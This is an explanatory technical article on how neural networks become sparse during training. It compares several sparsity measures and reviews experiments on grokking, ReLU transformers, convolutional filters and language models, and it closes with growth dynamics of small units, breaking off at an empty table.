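# Sparsification during training and its link to generalisation in neural networks

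## Units, weights and the different meanings of sparsity

Sparsification during training is a fall in the share of a neural network that affects its output. A network of a thousand units may start with all of them in use and end with a handful accounting for nearly all of its output, although nobody removed the others. Engineers care about this because idle parts waste memory and computing time. Learning theorists are interested because, in some experiments, the fall coincides with a jump in the network's accuracy on examples outside its training data, sometimes long after it has fitted that data. Researchers disagree about whether the fall explains the jump. The question is hard to settle partly because "sparse" has several meanings, and a network can be sparse in one sense but not at all in another.

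### The network and its training

A two-layer network is enough to show everything that matters here. For an input x, which is a list of numbers, it computes

f(x) = u₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + uₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Each term of the sum is one unit, or hidden neuron. Unit i multiplies the input by its incoming weights wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ, applies the ReLU and passes the result on through its outgoing weight uᵢ. A unit fires on an input when its ReLU returns a positive number. If the network must choose among many answers, uᵢ becomes a list with one weight per answer, and the answer with the largest output wins.

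The norm of a unit is the length of the vector of its incoming and outgoing weights, √(|wᵢ|² + |uᵢ|²). Ignoring the constant bᵢ, a unit can add at most |wᵢ|·|uᵢ|·|x| to the output, which is at most half the squared norm times |x|. So a unit with a tiny norm has a tiny influence on the output. Some studies count only incoming weights, in which case a small norm doesn't guarantee a small influence, because a large outgoing weight can make up for small incoming ones.

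Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. Gradient descent works out the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a little way downhill. The stochastic version estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to every step. Weight decay adds a constant shrinkage, so that one step becomes

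θ ← (1 − ηλ)·θ − η·(slope of the loss at θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, every weight loses 0.1% of its value per step. A weight that makes no difference to the loss has nothing to offset this, and after 1,000 steps it is down to 37% of its starting value.

Training error is the share of wrong answers a network gives on the examples used to train it, and test error is the share it gets wrong on examples held back from training. A network generalises when its test error is low. It can also reach zero training error while doing no better than guessing on the test examples, in which case people say it has memorised the data.

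### Grokking, and what "phase transition" means

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in a workshop paper from OpenAI, *Grokking* (2021); later studies cite their longer version, also called *Grokking* (2022). Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where x/y means the number z from 0 to 96 for which z·y leaves the remainder x on division by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 49·2 = 98, which leaves 1. Since y cannot be zero, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such equations. They trained the network on half of these and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing indicated that 4 comes after 3. A blind guess would be right about 1% of the time.

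The network was a small transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights. It answered the training equations almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. This rise was spread over about 900,000 steps, so it looks sudden mainly on a logarithmic time axis. The loss on the test equations rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, then fell.

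The delay depends on how scarce the data are. In another task, the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained on 25 to 30% of the table and found that removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With plentiful data, the training and test curves rose more or less together. For some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps with any amount of training data up to 95% of the table.

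The role of weight decay, the obvious explanation for any shrinking, is ambiguous in this first report. On the permutation task it was the most effective intervention tried, and it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. But the division run described above used no weight decay. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, later obtained grokking in a two-layer network with plain gradient descent and no regularisation (the general term for weight decay and similar constraints). An account that requires weight decay cannot explain these runs.

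Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic tables. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the algorithmic tasks where it had first appeared. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. Neither method has hidden units that could drop out, so a loss of units cannot explain every case of grokking, though it may explain some.

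Many authors call the jump in test accuracy a phase transition, mostly meaning that the curve is steep. The term is stricter in physics. A magnet loses its magnetisation when heated to its critical temperature. Close to that point, the magnetisation follows a power law in the distance from the critical temperature, with an exponent that does not depend on microscopic detail. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out these laws as background to a theory of grokking. Strictly, the change is sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore argues that a claim of a phase transition in training needs an order parameter, a statistic that is small in one regime and large in the other, and that the change in it should sharpen as width, data or compute grows. Preferably, this statistic is not test accuracy, since the jump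 in test accuracy is what needs explaining.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They treated the modulus p as the size of the system and a statistic of the network's internal representation as the order parameter. Curves for different p crossed at a shared boundary, as they do at a physical transition, and a model comparison strongly disfavoured a smooth change (a gap of 16.8 on the Akaike criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters). What type of transition it would be remains open. Older papers on sparsification use the phrase "phase transition" freely but did not run this test.

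### Four measures of sparsity

The traditional measure of sparsity counts the weights that equal zero. This works badly for trained networks because weight decay repeatedly multiplies a weight by a factor such as 0.999, which never brings it to exactly zero. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) point out that the count also treats an infinitesimal value like a large one. Counting weights below a threshold instead makes the result depend on the threshold. Counting also ignores how the total is distributed among the remaining weights. For example, the lists 0, 1, 3, 5 and 0, 2, 3, 4 each have one zero, but the largest entries make up more of the total in the first. Hurley and Rickard checked fifteen measures against six common-sense requirements, and only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, met them all.

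The active-unit count is the smallest number of units that reproduces the full network's predictions on given inputs. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) estimate it by ranking units by the size of their incoming weights, deleting from the bottom, and stopping just before any prediction changes. They call the result "effective sparsity", which is confusing because a lower number means a sparser network. In their experiment on parity, the count fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. Because the procedure tries only one order of deletion, based on incoming weights alone, a different set of fewer units might reproduce the same predictions. The count also holds only for the inputs tested.

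Activation sparsity is the share of units that output zero on a given input, averaged over inputs. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured its complement, the percentage of nonzero outputs after the ReLU. Before training that percentage is about 50, because random weights make the ReLU's input positive about as often as negative. Activation sparsity therefore starts at about 50%, and only a departure from that level is notable.

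A unit can fire rarely without being permanently inactive. In the first layer that Li and colleagues examined in a trained T5, a language model from Google, about 93.5% of the units fired on less than a tenth of the inputs, but every unit fired at least once. Measuring activity as a percentage or as a count can also lead to opposite conclusions. When they made T5 wider, the percentage of units firing on an input fell, but the number rose.

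Frequency sparsity applies where the inputs have a natural order, as the numbers in modular arithmetic do. A unit then has one incoming weight for each number from 0 to p − 1, and these weights trace a curve. The Fourier transform rewrites the curve as a sum of waves and gives a coefficient c for each. The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, measures how concentrated the coefficients are:

IPR = (c₁⁴ + c₂⁴ + …) / (c₁² + c₂² + …)²

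If only one coefficient, c, is nonzero, the numerator and denominator are both c⁴ and the IPR is 1. If n coefficients equal c and the rest are zero, the IPR is n·c⁴/(n·c²)², or 1/n. One can therefore read 1/IPR as the effective number of waves in the unit. Gromov borrowed the measure from the physics of localisation, reasoning that random weights spread over all frequencies, while the periodic weights that solve modular addition are concentrated at a few.

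The IPR can distinguish units within one network. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition with some deliberately wrong answers. Without regularisation, the units fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low IPR. They attribute generalisation to the high-IPR units and the memorised errors to the low-IPR units. But a high IPR is not specific to grokking, since *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports units with a single dominant frequency both in networks that grokked and in networks that learned without the delay.

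The IPR rises only from 0.05 to 0.1 when the number of equal waves falls from twenty to ten, but from 0.5 to 1 when it falls from two to one. Hurley and Rickard, who list the same formula under the name of kurtosis, observed that it barely changes until the data are already quite sparse. A late, steep rise in IPR may therefore be partly an effect of the formula. The value also depends on the form of the transform. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate sine and cosine coefficients, so a pure cosine has an IPR of 1. A transform into complex exponentials splits the same cosine into two equal parts, which gives an IPR of 1/2.

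### How the measures disagree

In a layer of four units with norms 3, 3, 0.01 and 0.01, the bound given earlier implies that a unit of norm 3 can add up to 4.5·|x| to the output, and a unit of norm 0.01 at most 0.00005·|x|, which is 90,000 times less. The two small units can be removed without changing any answer, unless some input lies almost exactly on the border between two answers, so the active-unit count is two. Activation sparsity is still 0% if all four units fire on every input, even weakly, and the layer may also have no weights that are exactly zero.

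In another example, four units of equal norm each fire on a different quarter of the inputs. For instance, there could be four equally common inputs, with each unit having weight 1 for its own input and −1 for the other three. On any input, three of the four units output zero, so activation sparsity is 75%. No unit can be removed, because the network would then output zero on a quarter of its inputs. The active-unit count is four out of four, and no weight is near zero. The T5 layer, where units fire rarely but none is always silent, looks more like this example than the first.

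A single unit illustrates the third case. Let its incoming weights be cos(2π·3j/23), for j from 0 to 22. None of the 23 weights is zero; the smallest are about 0.07 in size. The IPR of the weights themselves is 0.065, roughly the value for 15 equal nonzero weights. After the Fourier transform, only one coefficient remains, at frequency 3, and the IPR is 1. If the inputs are the integers from 0 to 22 and bᵢ is zero, the unit fires on 11 of them, so its activation sparsity is 52%, about what one expects with random weights.

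Trained networks can also be sparse in frequency without losing units. When He et al. trained 512 units on addition modulo 23, the weights of each unit settled into very nearly one cosine, while the units stayed similar in magnitude. That layer is about as sparse in frequency as it can be.

The claim that a network became sparse can be checked only if it specifies a measure of sparsity. Three questions then remain. Does sparsification happen in ordinary training, or only in small experiments built to show it? Is it driven by weight decay or by one of the other candidate causes? Does it explain generalisation, or do the two merely tend to occur together?

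## Whether ordinary networks become sparse when trained

Transformers with ReLU activations become very sparse in ordinary training, if sparsity is measured as the share of units that output zero on a given input. With a different measure, activation function or optimiser, sparsity can stay the same or even fall during training. Sparsity also emerges in networks trained on pure noise, so sparsity alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything that generalises.

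### ReLU transformers

Li and colleagues trained T5-Base, which has 24 layers of 3,072 units each, to fill in missing stretches of text from web pages. Averaged over the layers, the share of nonzero outputs fell from the usual 50% or so at the start of training to 2.7% at the end (the paper's abstract gives 3.0%). At 2.7%, about 83 units per layer are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The densest layer ended at 12.0% and the sparsest at 1.1%. Most of the fall came early in training, and the percentages then stayed fairly stable.

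In T5, the percentages of nonzero outputs on held-out text almost matched those on the training text. ViT, a transformer that classifies images, also became sparse, with 6.3% of outputs nonzero after training. ViT normally uses the GELU, a smoother activation function, but Li and colleagues replaced it with the ReLU so that they could count exact zeros. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Other architectures were less sparse. In ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks, more than 10% of outputs were nonzero in every layer, and in one type of layer of the MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, more than half were.

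Deeper networks were sparser. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% nonzero outputs, a level that no layer of the shallower versions reached. Widening the network lowers the percentage of units that fire but not their number, so a wider T5 does more computation per token even though a larger share of its units is inactive.

Even the least active units of a trained T5 fire occasionally, so this sparsity does not mean that units can be removed. Li and colleagues checked the first layer on 409,600 tokens. The least active unit fired on about four of them (0.001%), and 99% of the units fired on more than 1%. The other layers looked similar. A network can thus have an activation sparsity of 97% and still need nearly all its units. Li and colleagues did not measure the active-unit count.

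### Training on noise

Sparsity might come from the labels, which sort the data into a compact set of categories, or from natural images, which vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. It might also arise because large networks have more capacity than they need to fit their training data. Li and colleagues tested each explanation by removing the supposed cause and training ViT again. They started with ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in 21,000 categories.

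They replaced 50%, 70% or 100% of the labels with random ones. The share of nonzero outputs fell as the share of random labels rose to 70%. With entirely random labels, the first five layers became sparser and the other seven denser, but every layer still had less than 10% nonzero outputs. When they instead kept the labels and replaced each image with random pixels, the early layers again became sparser and the last few denser, and every layer stayed below 10%.

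To remove the excess capacity, they generated a new random image with a random label for every training example, so the network never saw the same pair twice and memorisation was useless. The first four layers still became sparser than in normal training. Some middle layers were considerably denser, with 10 to 20% of their outputs nonzero, but this was still far below the 50% at the start.

When all the labels are random, nothing the network learns can help it on new examples. Activation sparsity appeared anyway, so it is not sufficient for generalisation. To explain generalisation by sparsification, one therefore needs either a different measure of sparsity or an extra condition that the noise experiments fail to meet. The controls do not show whether a network could generalise well without becoming sparse. The data do matter to some extent, because changing them shifted the sparsity from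 some layers to others.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 32 to 131,072 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on random substitutes for it. With unlimited random data, the networks learned nothing, and their accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. They were still extremely sparse, with the share of nonzero outputs close to zero. On a fixed set of random data, this share peaked at about the width where the network could just fit the data. On the real digits, which networks of every width could fit, it fell as width increased.

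### The push at the start of training

Li and colleagues suggest that the sparsity comes from the training process itself, and they support this with a calculation of the gradient at initialisation. Write zᵢ for the number that enters the ReLU of unit i, uᵢ for the unit's outgoing weights, and y for the correct answer. Take the squared error, L = ½·|f(x) − y|², as the loss. If unit i fires, the slope of the loss with respect to zᵢ is

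uᵢ·(f(x) − y) = zᵢ·|uᵢ|² + (sum over other units j of ReLU(zⱼ)·(uᵢ·uⱼ)) − uᵢ·y

Before training, the outgoing weights are random, with an average of zero, and unrelated to each other and to y. The second and third terms therefore average to zero over the random draw. The first term's average is positive because zᵢ is positive for a firing unit. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so on average its first step lowers the output of every unit that fires.

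For example, suppose a network has one unit with z = 2, its outgoing weight is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the correct answer is 3. With +1, the network outputs 2, the slope is 1·(2 − 3) = −1, and descent raises the unit. With −1, it outputs −2, the slope is −1·(−2 − 3) = 5, and descent lowers the unit five times as strongly. The average slope is 2, so descent lowers the unit on average. A random unit adds a random error to the output, and lowering its activation reduces that error whatever the right answer is, so the argument works equally well for random labels. Li and colleagues prove the same result for the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification.

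The proof covers only the beginning of training. After the first update, the outgoing weights depend on y, and the terms that cancelled may no longer cancel. The average slope for the squared error is also proportional to zᵢ, so the push fades as a unit approaches zero, and the theorem doesn't establish that the unit will cross zero. The evidence that units do cross zero is empirical. In BERT, another transformer language model, the inputs to the activation function averaged zero at the start, and the average soon turned negative. The shift also occurred with the GELU and sigmoid activation functions.

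The network with tanh, an activation function that is negative for negative inputs and positive for positive ones, did not become sparse, and its accuracy was lower. The same calculation gives a reason for the lack of sparsity. With tanh, the average push moves units' inputs towards zero from both sides instead of into a flat region where the units stay inactive.

### Forcing a network to be sparser

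Li and colleagues also imposed sparsity throughout training by keeping only the k largest outputs in each layer and setting the rest to zero. This is a stronger test than observing sparsity in a trained network, because the experimenter controls how sparse the network is. With k = 128, ViT uses at most 4.2% of the 3,072 units in a layer. Without the limit, it used 5.67% after training on ImageNet-1k, a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, so the limit is only moderately stricter than the sparsity that ordinary training produced.

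The limit made no difference to accuracy on clean images, but it helped when the training labels were wrong. It raised accuracy on the evaluation images from 59.44% to 62.13% with 40% random labels, and from 25.35% to 30.80% with 80%. At 80%, the unmodified network began to overfit at around step 45,000, when its training accuracy kept rising but its evaluation accuracy fell. The restricted network kept improving until the end of training.

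The network also performed better on corrupted images and had a lower calibration error, which is the gap between a network's confidence in its predictions and how often they are correct. Li and colleagues obtained similar effects by adding to the loss a penalty on the units' outputs. An L1 penalty is the sum of the outputs' absolute values, while an L2 penalty weighs large outputs more heavily.

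| ViT trained on ImageNet-1k | Nonzero outputs | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, Gaussian noise added | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.67% | 74.85% | 39.54% | 8.42% |
| 128 largest outputs kept | at most 4.2% | 74.83% | 42.29% | 7.48% |
| L1 penalty, weight 0.01 | 4.52% | 74.98% | 42.78% | 6.86% |
| L2 penalty, weight 0.1 | 4.43% | 74.67% | 40.48% | 7.64% |

The two penalties produced almost the same share of nonzero outputs, yet the network with the L1 penalty was 2.3 percentage points more accurate on noisy images, so that share can't be the whole cause of the improvement. More sparsity was also not always better, since the strongest L1 penalty reduced the share to 1.60% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 percentage points.

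The benefits appeared when labels or images were corrupted, and accuracy under normal conditions barely changed. Li and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they regard it as a sign that sparsity helps to explain why large networks generalise.

### Whole filters in image networks

A convolutional network applies each unit, called a filter, at every position of an image. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2018) found that ordinary training can leave many of the same filters inactive on every image. This is much closer to losing units than anything seen in T5.

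Their networks use batch normalisation, which standardises the output of each filter, multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned constant β. They counted a filter as inactive if the size of γ was below 0.001. A second criterion, that the filter's output did not exceed 10⁻¹² on any training image, gave nearly the same counts. Setting the inactive filters to zero did not affect the test error. The measure is therefore similar to the active-unit count, although it requires the same error rate rather than identical predictions.

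The results depend heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, whereas Adam and Adadelta adapt the step size to each weight's recent slopes. The results also depend on the method used to shrink the weights. Weight decay directly shrinks the weights after each step. L2 regularisation, here applied to the weights and not the outputs, adds the shrinkage to the slope, so the optimiser rescales it with the rest of the slope. The table gives results for a network with seven convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

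| Optimiser | Regularisation | Inactive filters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | L2, 0.00001 | 0% | 10.5% |
| SGD | L2, 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% |
| Adam | none | 0% | 11.0% |
| Adam | L2, 0.0001 | 70% | 10.5% |
| Adam | weight decay, 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% |
| Adadelta | L2, 0.0001 | 1% | 10.2% |

The networks in the first and fourth rows both made errors on 10.5% of the test images, although one kept all its filters and the other lost 70% of them. The network with the lowest error in the table lost almost none. On this task, a network did not have to lose filters to generalise, and losing most of them did no harm.

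Filter sparsity almost disappeared without regularisation. Mehta and colleagues attribute the sparsity to selective filters, which respond to few images, so the loss rarely corrects them while the regulariser shrinks them at every step. Adam produced more of these filters than SGD, and L2 regularisation affected them especially strongly when combined with Adam.

Sparsity also depended on how much spare capacity the network had. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, Adam with the same L2 setting left 47% of filters inactive, compared with 70% on CIFAR-10. Halving the number of filters in all layers but the first reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 51%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and much larger images, at most 0.2% were inactive. VGG-16, a larger network, lost 86% of its filters on CIFAR-10 but only about 7% (292 of 4,224) on ImageNet. The highest figures come from networks that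 were too large for their task, so they are unlikely to apply to networks trained near the limit of their capacity.

Batch size, the number of examples used for each step, also affected sparsity. When Mehta and colleagues raised it from 20 to 160 on CIFAR-100, with the number of steps unchanged, the share of inactive filters fell from 57% to 29% and the test error rose from 35.2% to 44.3%. The CIFAR-10 runs did not show the same link between sparsity and generalisation. The same change in batch size lowered the share of inactive filters from 70% to 61%, but the error stayed between 10.1% and 11.1%, with no clear trend. Batch size affects training in several ways at once, so the correlation on CIFAR-100 may have little to do with the filters.

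### Language models without exact zeros

Most current language models have replaced the ReLU with the GELU or the SiLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For z = −5, the ReLU returns 0 and the SiLU about −0.03. The units are usually gated as well, so each has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies the SiLU of one weighted sum by the other sum. The outputs of these units are often small but almost never exactly zero. Li and colleagues measured activation sparsity by counting zeros, which would give about 0% for almost any such model.

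The choice of activation function affects how sparse a network becomes, as well as how its sparsity is counted. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), an early comparison, covers models with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. It reports very similar performance with the ReLU, the GELU and the SiLU, but much lower sparsity without the ReLU.

Newer studies measure how many outputs can be set to zero before the model gets noticeably worse. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep a layer's largest outputs until their absolute values add up to a fraction p of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. If five units output 6, −3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the absolute values total 10. With p = 0.9, the first two outputs are enough and the other three are set to zero, so the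 sparsity is 60%. The researchers then lower p until the model retains only 99% of its original accuracy, and call the sparsity at that point the critical sparsity.

They applied this to Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5, and averaged accuracy over nine standard tasks. All the models tolerated substantial sparsity, and larger ones generally tolerated more, though size alone did not determine how much. Many outputs were also dispensable in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of 128 groups of units in a layer, even within the selected groups.

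The tolerance varied considerably from task to task. In LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by gradually filling in a masked sequence, the critical sparsity of the units' outputs averaged 68% over ten tasks. It was 51% on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, and 83% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. A sparsity figure for a model is therefore hard to interpret unless the task is also given.

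These numbers are also not comparable with T5's 97%, because even in a long list of normally distributed random numbers, half the entries can be set to zero at p = 0.8. Critical sparsity also cannot show a fall from the start of training, because an untrained model answers at chance and still does so when most of its outputs are zero. Szatkowski and colleagues measured finished models, so their results establish that current language models are sparse in this sense, but not how they became sparse.

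Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, followed models through training. They skipped units whose contribution to the layer's output, including outgoing weights, fell below a threshold. They set the thresholds so that every layer had the same relative error, and raised that error until perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was 1% higher. The activation ratio is the share of units that remained. The choice of measure matters even for the ReLU. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, this ratio was 61% lower than the share of nonzero outputs, because many units that fired contributed almost nothing.

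Luo and colleagues trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with each activation function, and found that the activation ratio moved in opposite directions as the amount of training data D grew:

ReLU: A(D) = A₀ + exp(b − c·Dᵅ)

SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c/Dᵅ

Here b, c, α and A₀ are constants fitted separately for each model, with c and α positive. With more data, ReLU models became sparser as their formula fell towards its limit A₀, while SiLU models became denser as theirs rose towards it. The two performed about equally well on tests of reasoning and reading. This is strong evidence against a general rule that language models improve by becoming sparser. A larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters and trained on almost 800 billion tokens, followed the same downward curve, with a fitted limit of 6.48%.

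The activation ratio also kept changing after the loss had nearly levelled off, so a network can keep becoming sparser or denser with little visible effect on its performance.

Whether larger models are sparser remains unclear. Luo and colleagues found that the limit A₀ hardly depended on size. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose by 1.7 percentage points with the ReLU and fell by 2.7 with the SiLU. Li and colleagues found clear effects of size, as did Szatkowski and colleagues. Different set-ups may explain part of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth similar and extrapolated to unlimited data, whereas Li and colleagues varied width and depth separately. Smaller models also approached their limits faster, so comparing models after a fixed amount of training can give a different result from comparing their limits.

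### Concentration that rises and falls

Sparsity can both rise and fall even within one training run. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, trained a transformer on an artificial network of facts. Each fact links two entities by a relation, and some facts follow from others by rules, much as "grandparent" follows from two steps of "parent". Given one entity and a relation, the model had to name the other entity. The researchers followed training most closely in a version with 1.34 billion parameters, though they call the model toy-sized.

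They measured the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which a transformer computes its prediction. These numbers are sums of the contributions of many units, so this is not a measure of activation sparsity or the active-unit count. Their statistic, Top-5% Energy, is the share of the sum of squares that comes from the largest 5% of the numbers. A higher value means the state is more concentrated.

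Top-5% Energy was about 0.275 at the start. It rose to between 0.315 and 0.318 around steps 1,300 to 1,400, while accuracy rose from near 10% to above 60%. It then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000, while accuracy held steady at about 75%. The figure for the largest 10% peaked at 0.483 and fell to 0.442. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the researchers saved the model only every 200 steps.

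A long list of normally distributed random numbers has a Top-5% Energy of 0.279 and a Top-10% Energy of 0.439. By this measure, the model ended training about as concentrated as random numbers, close to where it had started, and was modestly more concentrated at its peak. Researchers who stopped at step 1,400 would have reported that the representation becomes more concentrated as the model learns, while comparing only the first and last steps would have led them to report no change.

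Jin and colleagues interpret the rise as the selection of useful features and the decline as the spreading of well-learned information over more dimensions. They derive a similar rise and decline in a simplified mathematical model with weight decay. They also report that, in existing models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, the last hidden state is more concentrated when the input is harder. In Qwen2.5-7B, concentration increased steadily over the five difficulty levels of a set of 500 mathematics problems. They take high concentration as a sign that a model has not mastered the material, whereas one would expect the opposite if networks generalised by becoming sparse.

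## Why some units grow before others

When a network starts with very small weights, some units grow sooner than others. A modest difference in growth rate can leave a few units producing nearly all of the output, even if the rest do not shrink. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives the growth rates for two-layer networks. It assumes gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) without noise or weight decay, so the effects its theory explains do not depend on weight decay.

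### The growth law near zero

Consider a single unit whose weights, including the constant bᵢ, form a vector θ of length ρ, and suppose that this norm ρ is tiny. Write f_θ(x) for the unit's output and r(x) for the remaining error, which is the correct answer minus the output of the rest of the network. The utility of the unit is the average of their product over the inputs:

U(θ) = average of f_θ(x)·r(x)

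Utility measures how well the unit's output correlates with the remaining error. If it is positive, more of the same output would reduce the error. With the unit included, the squared-error loss is

average of ½·|r(x) − f_θ(x)|² = average of ½·|r(x)|² − U(θ) + average of ½·|f_θ(x)|²

The |r(x)|² term does not depend on the unit, and the |f_θ(x)|² term is negligible because it is the square of a tiny output. Lowering the loss therefore amounts to raising U.

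Doubling all the weights of a ReLU unit doubles both its outgoing weight and the result of the ReLU, so its output quadruples. More generally, the output of a small unit is proportional to ρ^κ, where κ is 2 for a ReLU unit and 3 for a unit that squares its weighted sum. The utility is then ρ^κ·Ū, where Ū is the utility the unit would have if its weights were rescaled to norm 1. The slope of ρ^κ·Ū with respect to ρ gives the growth law:

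rate of growth of ρ = η·κ·ρ^(κ−1)·Ū

For κ = 2, the rate is proportional to the norm, so a unit with constant positive Ū grows exponentially. A unit with negative Ū shrinks, but usually not for long, because training also turns its weights towards directions with higher utility.

The direction of the weights changes at a speed proportional to ρ^(κ−2), one power of ρ less than the growth rate of the norm, because the same small step turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one. With κ = 2, a unit of norm 0.001 turns as fast as a unit of norm 0.1, but its norm grows 100 times more slowly. Both norms grow by the same percentage in a given time, so the time needed to reach norm 1 from a starting norm ρ increases in proportion to ln(1/ρ), while the time needed to turn stays about the same. If a ReLU unit starts small enough, its direction settles long before it noticeably affects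 the output.

### Two alternating steps

If all weights are zero, every slope of the loss is also zero, although the loss could still fall. This point is a saddle, and a network that starts close to it takes a long time to leave. Kunin and colleagues describe what happens next with an algorithm that starts with all units dormant and alternates between two steps.

1. Each dormant unit turns towards a direction of higher utility and slowly grows. Dormant units do not affect one another, because their outputs are too small to change the remaining error. The loss stays flat until one unit reaches norm 1 and becomes active.
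2. The active units, including the new one, jointly lower the loss until it stops falling. The loss drops quickly. What remains of the error determines new utilities for the dormant units, which keep the norms and directions they have reached so far.

The steps repeat until no dormant units are left or the loss reaches a local minimum. The predicted loss curve is a staircase that stays flat before each activation and drops when it happens. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics because each flat stretch corresponds to a saddle, where adjusting the active units no longer lowers the loss and the other units are near zero.

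For κ = 2, the sum of 2·Ū over time, S, predicts when a unit activates. The unit's norm is ρ₀e^(ηS), where ρ₀ is its starting norm, so it reaches 1 when ηS = ln(1/ρ₀). A unit that turns towards a useful direction early can therefore activate before one that takes longer to turn but ends up with a higher utility.

### Two units with different utilities

Suppose that κ = 2 and η = 1, and that units A and B start with the same norm ρ₀. Their utilities Ū are fixed at 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. The growth law then gives

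norm of A = ρ₀·eᵗ

norm of B = ρ₀·e^(0.8·t)

A reaches norm 1 when eᵗ = 1/ρ₀, and B's norm is then ρ₀·(1/ρ₀)^0.8 = ρ₀^0.2. This is about 0.40 if the norms start at 0.01, but only 0.06 if they start at 0.000001. A unit's potential contribution to the output scales with the square of its norm, so B's is 16% of A's in the first case and 0.4% in the second, although B's utility is only a fifth lower. At 16%, B is hardly dormant any more, so the division into two separate steps is a rough approximation unless the weights start very small.

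A's output changes the remaining error, which can slow or stop B's growth. Without this change, B would grow from norm 0.01 to 1 by t = 5.8, soon after A does at t = 4.6. B's new utility equals its old utility minus the average product of the two units' outputs, with B's output again taken at norm 1. If A and B respond to different things, this product averages zero and B continues as before. If they overlap enough to lower B's utility from 0.4 to 0.1, B needs another 4.6 units of time to grow from 0.40 to 1, as long as A took to grow from 0.01 to 1. If the overlap removes all of B's utility, B stops growing unless it can turn towards some other part of the error.

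This kind of growth can reduce the number of units needed to reproduce a classifier's predictions without making any unit smaller. The predictions depend only on which output is largest, so at the start, when all units contribute similar tiny amounts, most of them are needed. Once a few units have grown, those few are enough. By Kunin and colleagues' definition, however, the number of active units has risen from zero. The same training run can therefore count as sparsification or its opposite, depending on how active units are defined. A falling active-unit count does not show whether unused units have shrunk, which can only be determined by tracking their norms.

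### Units that share a direction, and larger κ

With κ = 2, two units with the same Ū keep the ratio of their norms constant. If the norms start at 0.010 and 0.008, the smaller is 0.8 when the larger reaches 1, so both units remain in use. In this case, the theory predicts which features the network learns first, but not that only one unit will represent each feature.

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses one such case, with two ReLU units and normally distributed inputs. When the weights start small, both units quickly turn towards the same direction while their norms barely change. If the starting weights are well balanced, the norms then grow almost together until the network approaches a saddle, and the units separate only afterwards. In fully connected linear networks, where units have no activation function, Kunin and colleagues had to treat directions in the weights,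 rather than units, as what activates one at a time. Each direction generally draws on all hidden units, so such a network can be very simple, in the sense that it uses few directions, even though none of its units is idle.

With κ above 2, growth is slow for a long time and then explosive, so small differences between units become large. For κ = 3, under the growth law, 1/ρ falls at the constant rate 3·Ū. Of the two units with equal utility that started at 0.010 and 0.008, the smaller is only at 0.038 when the larger reaches 1. The table repeats the earlier example, with utilities of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, for both values of κ.

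| Starting norm of A and B | Norm of B when A reaches 1, κ = 2 | Norm of B when A reaches 1, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
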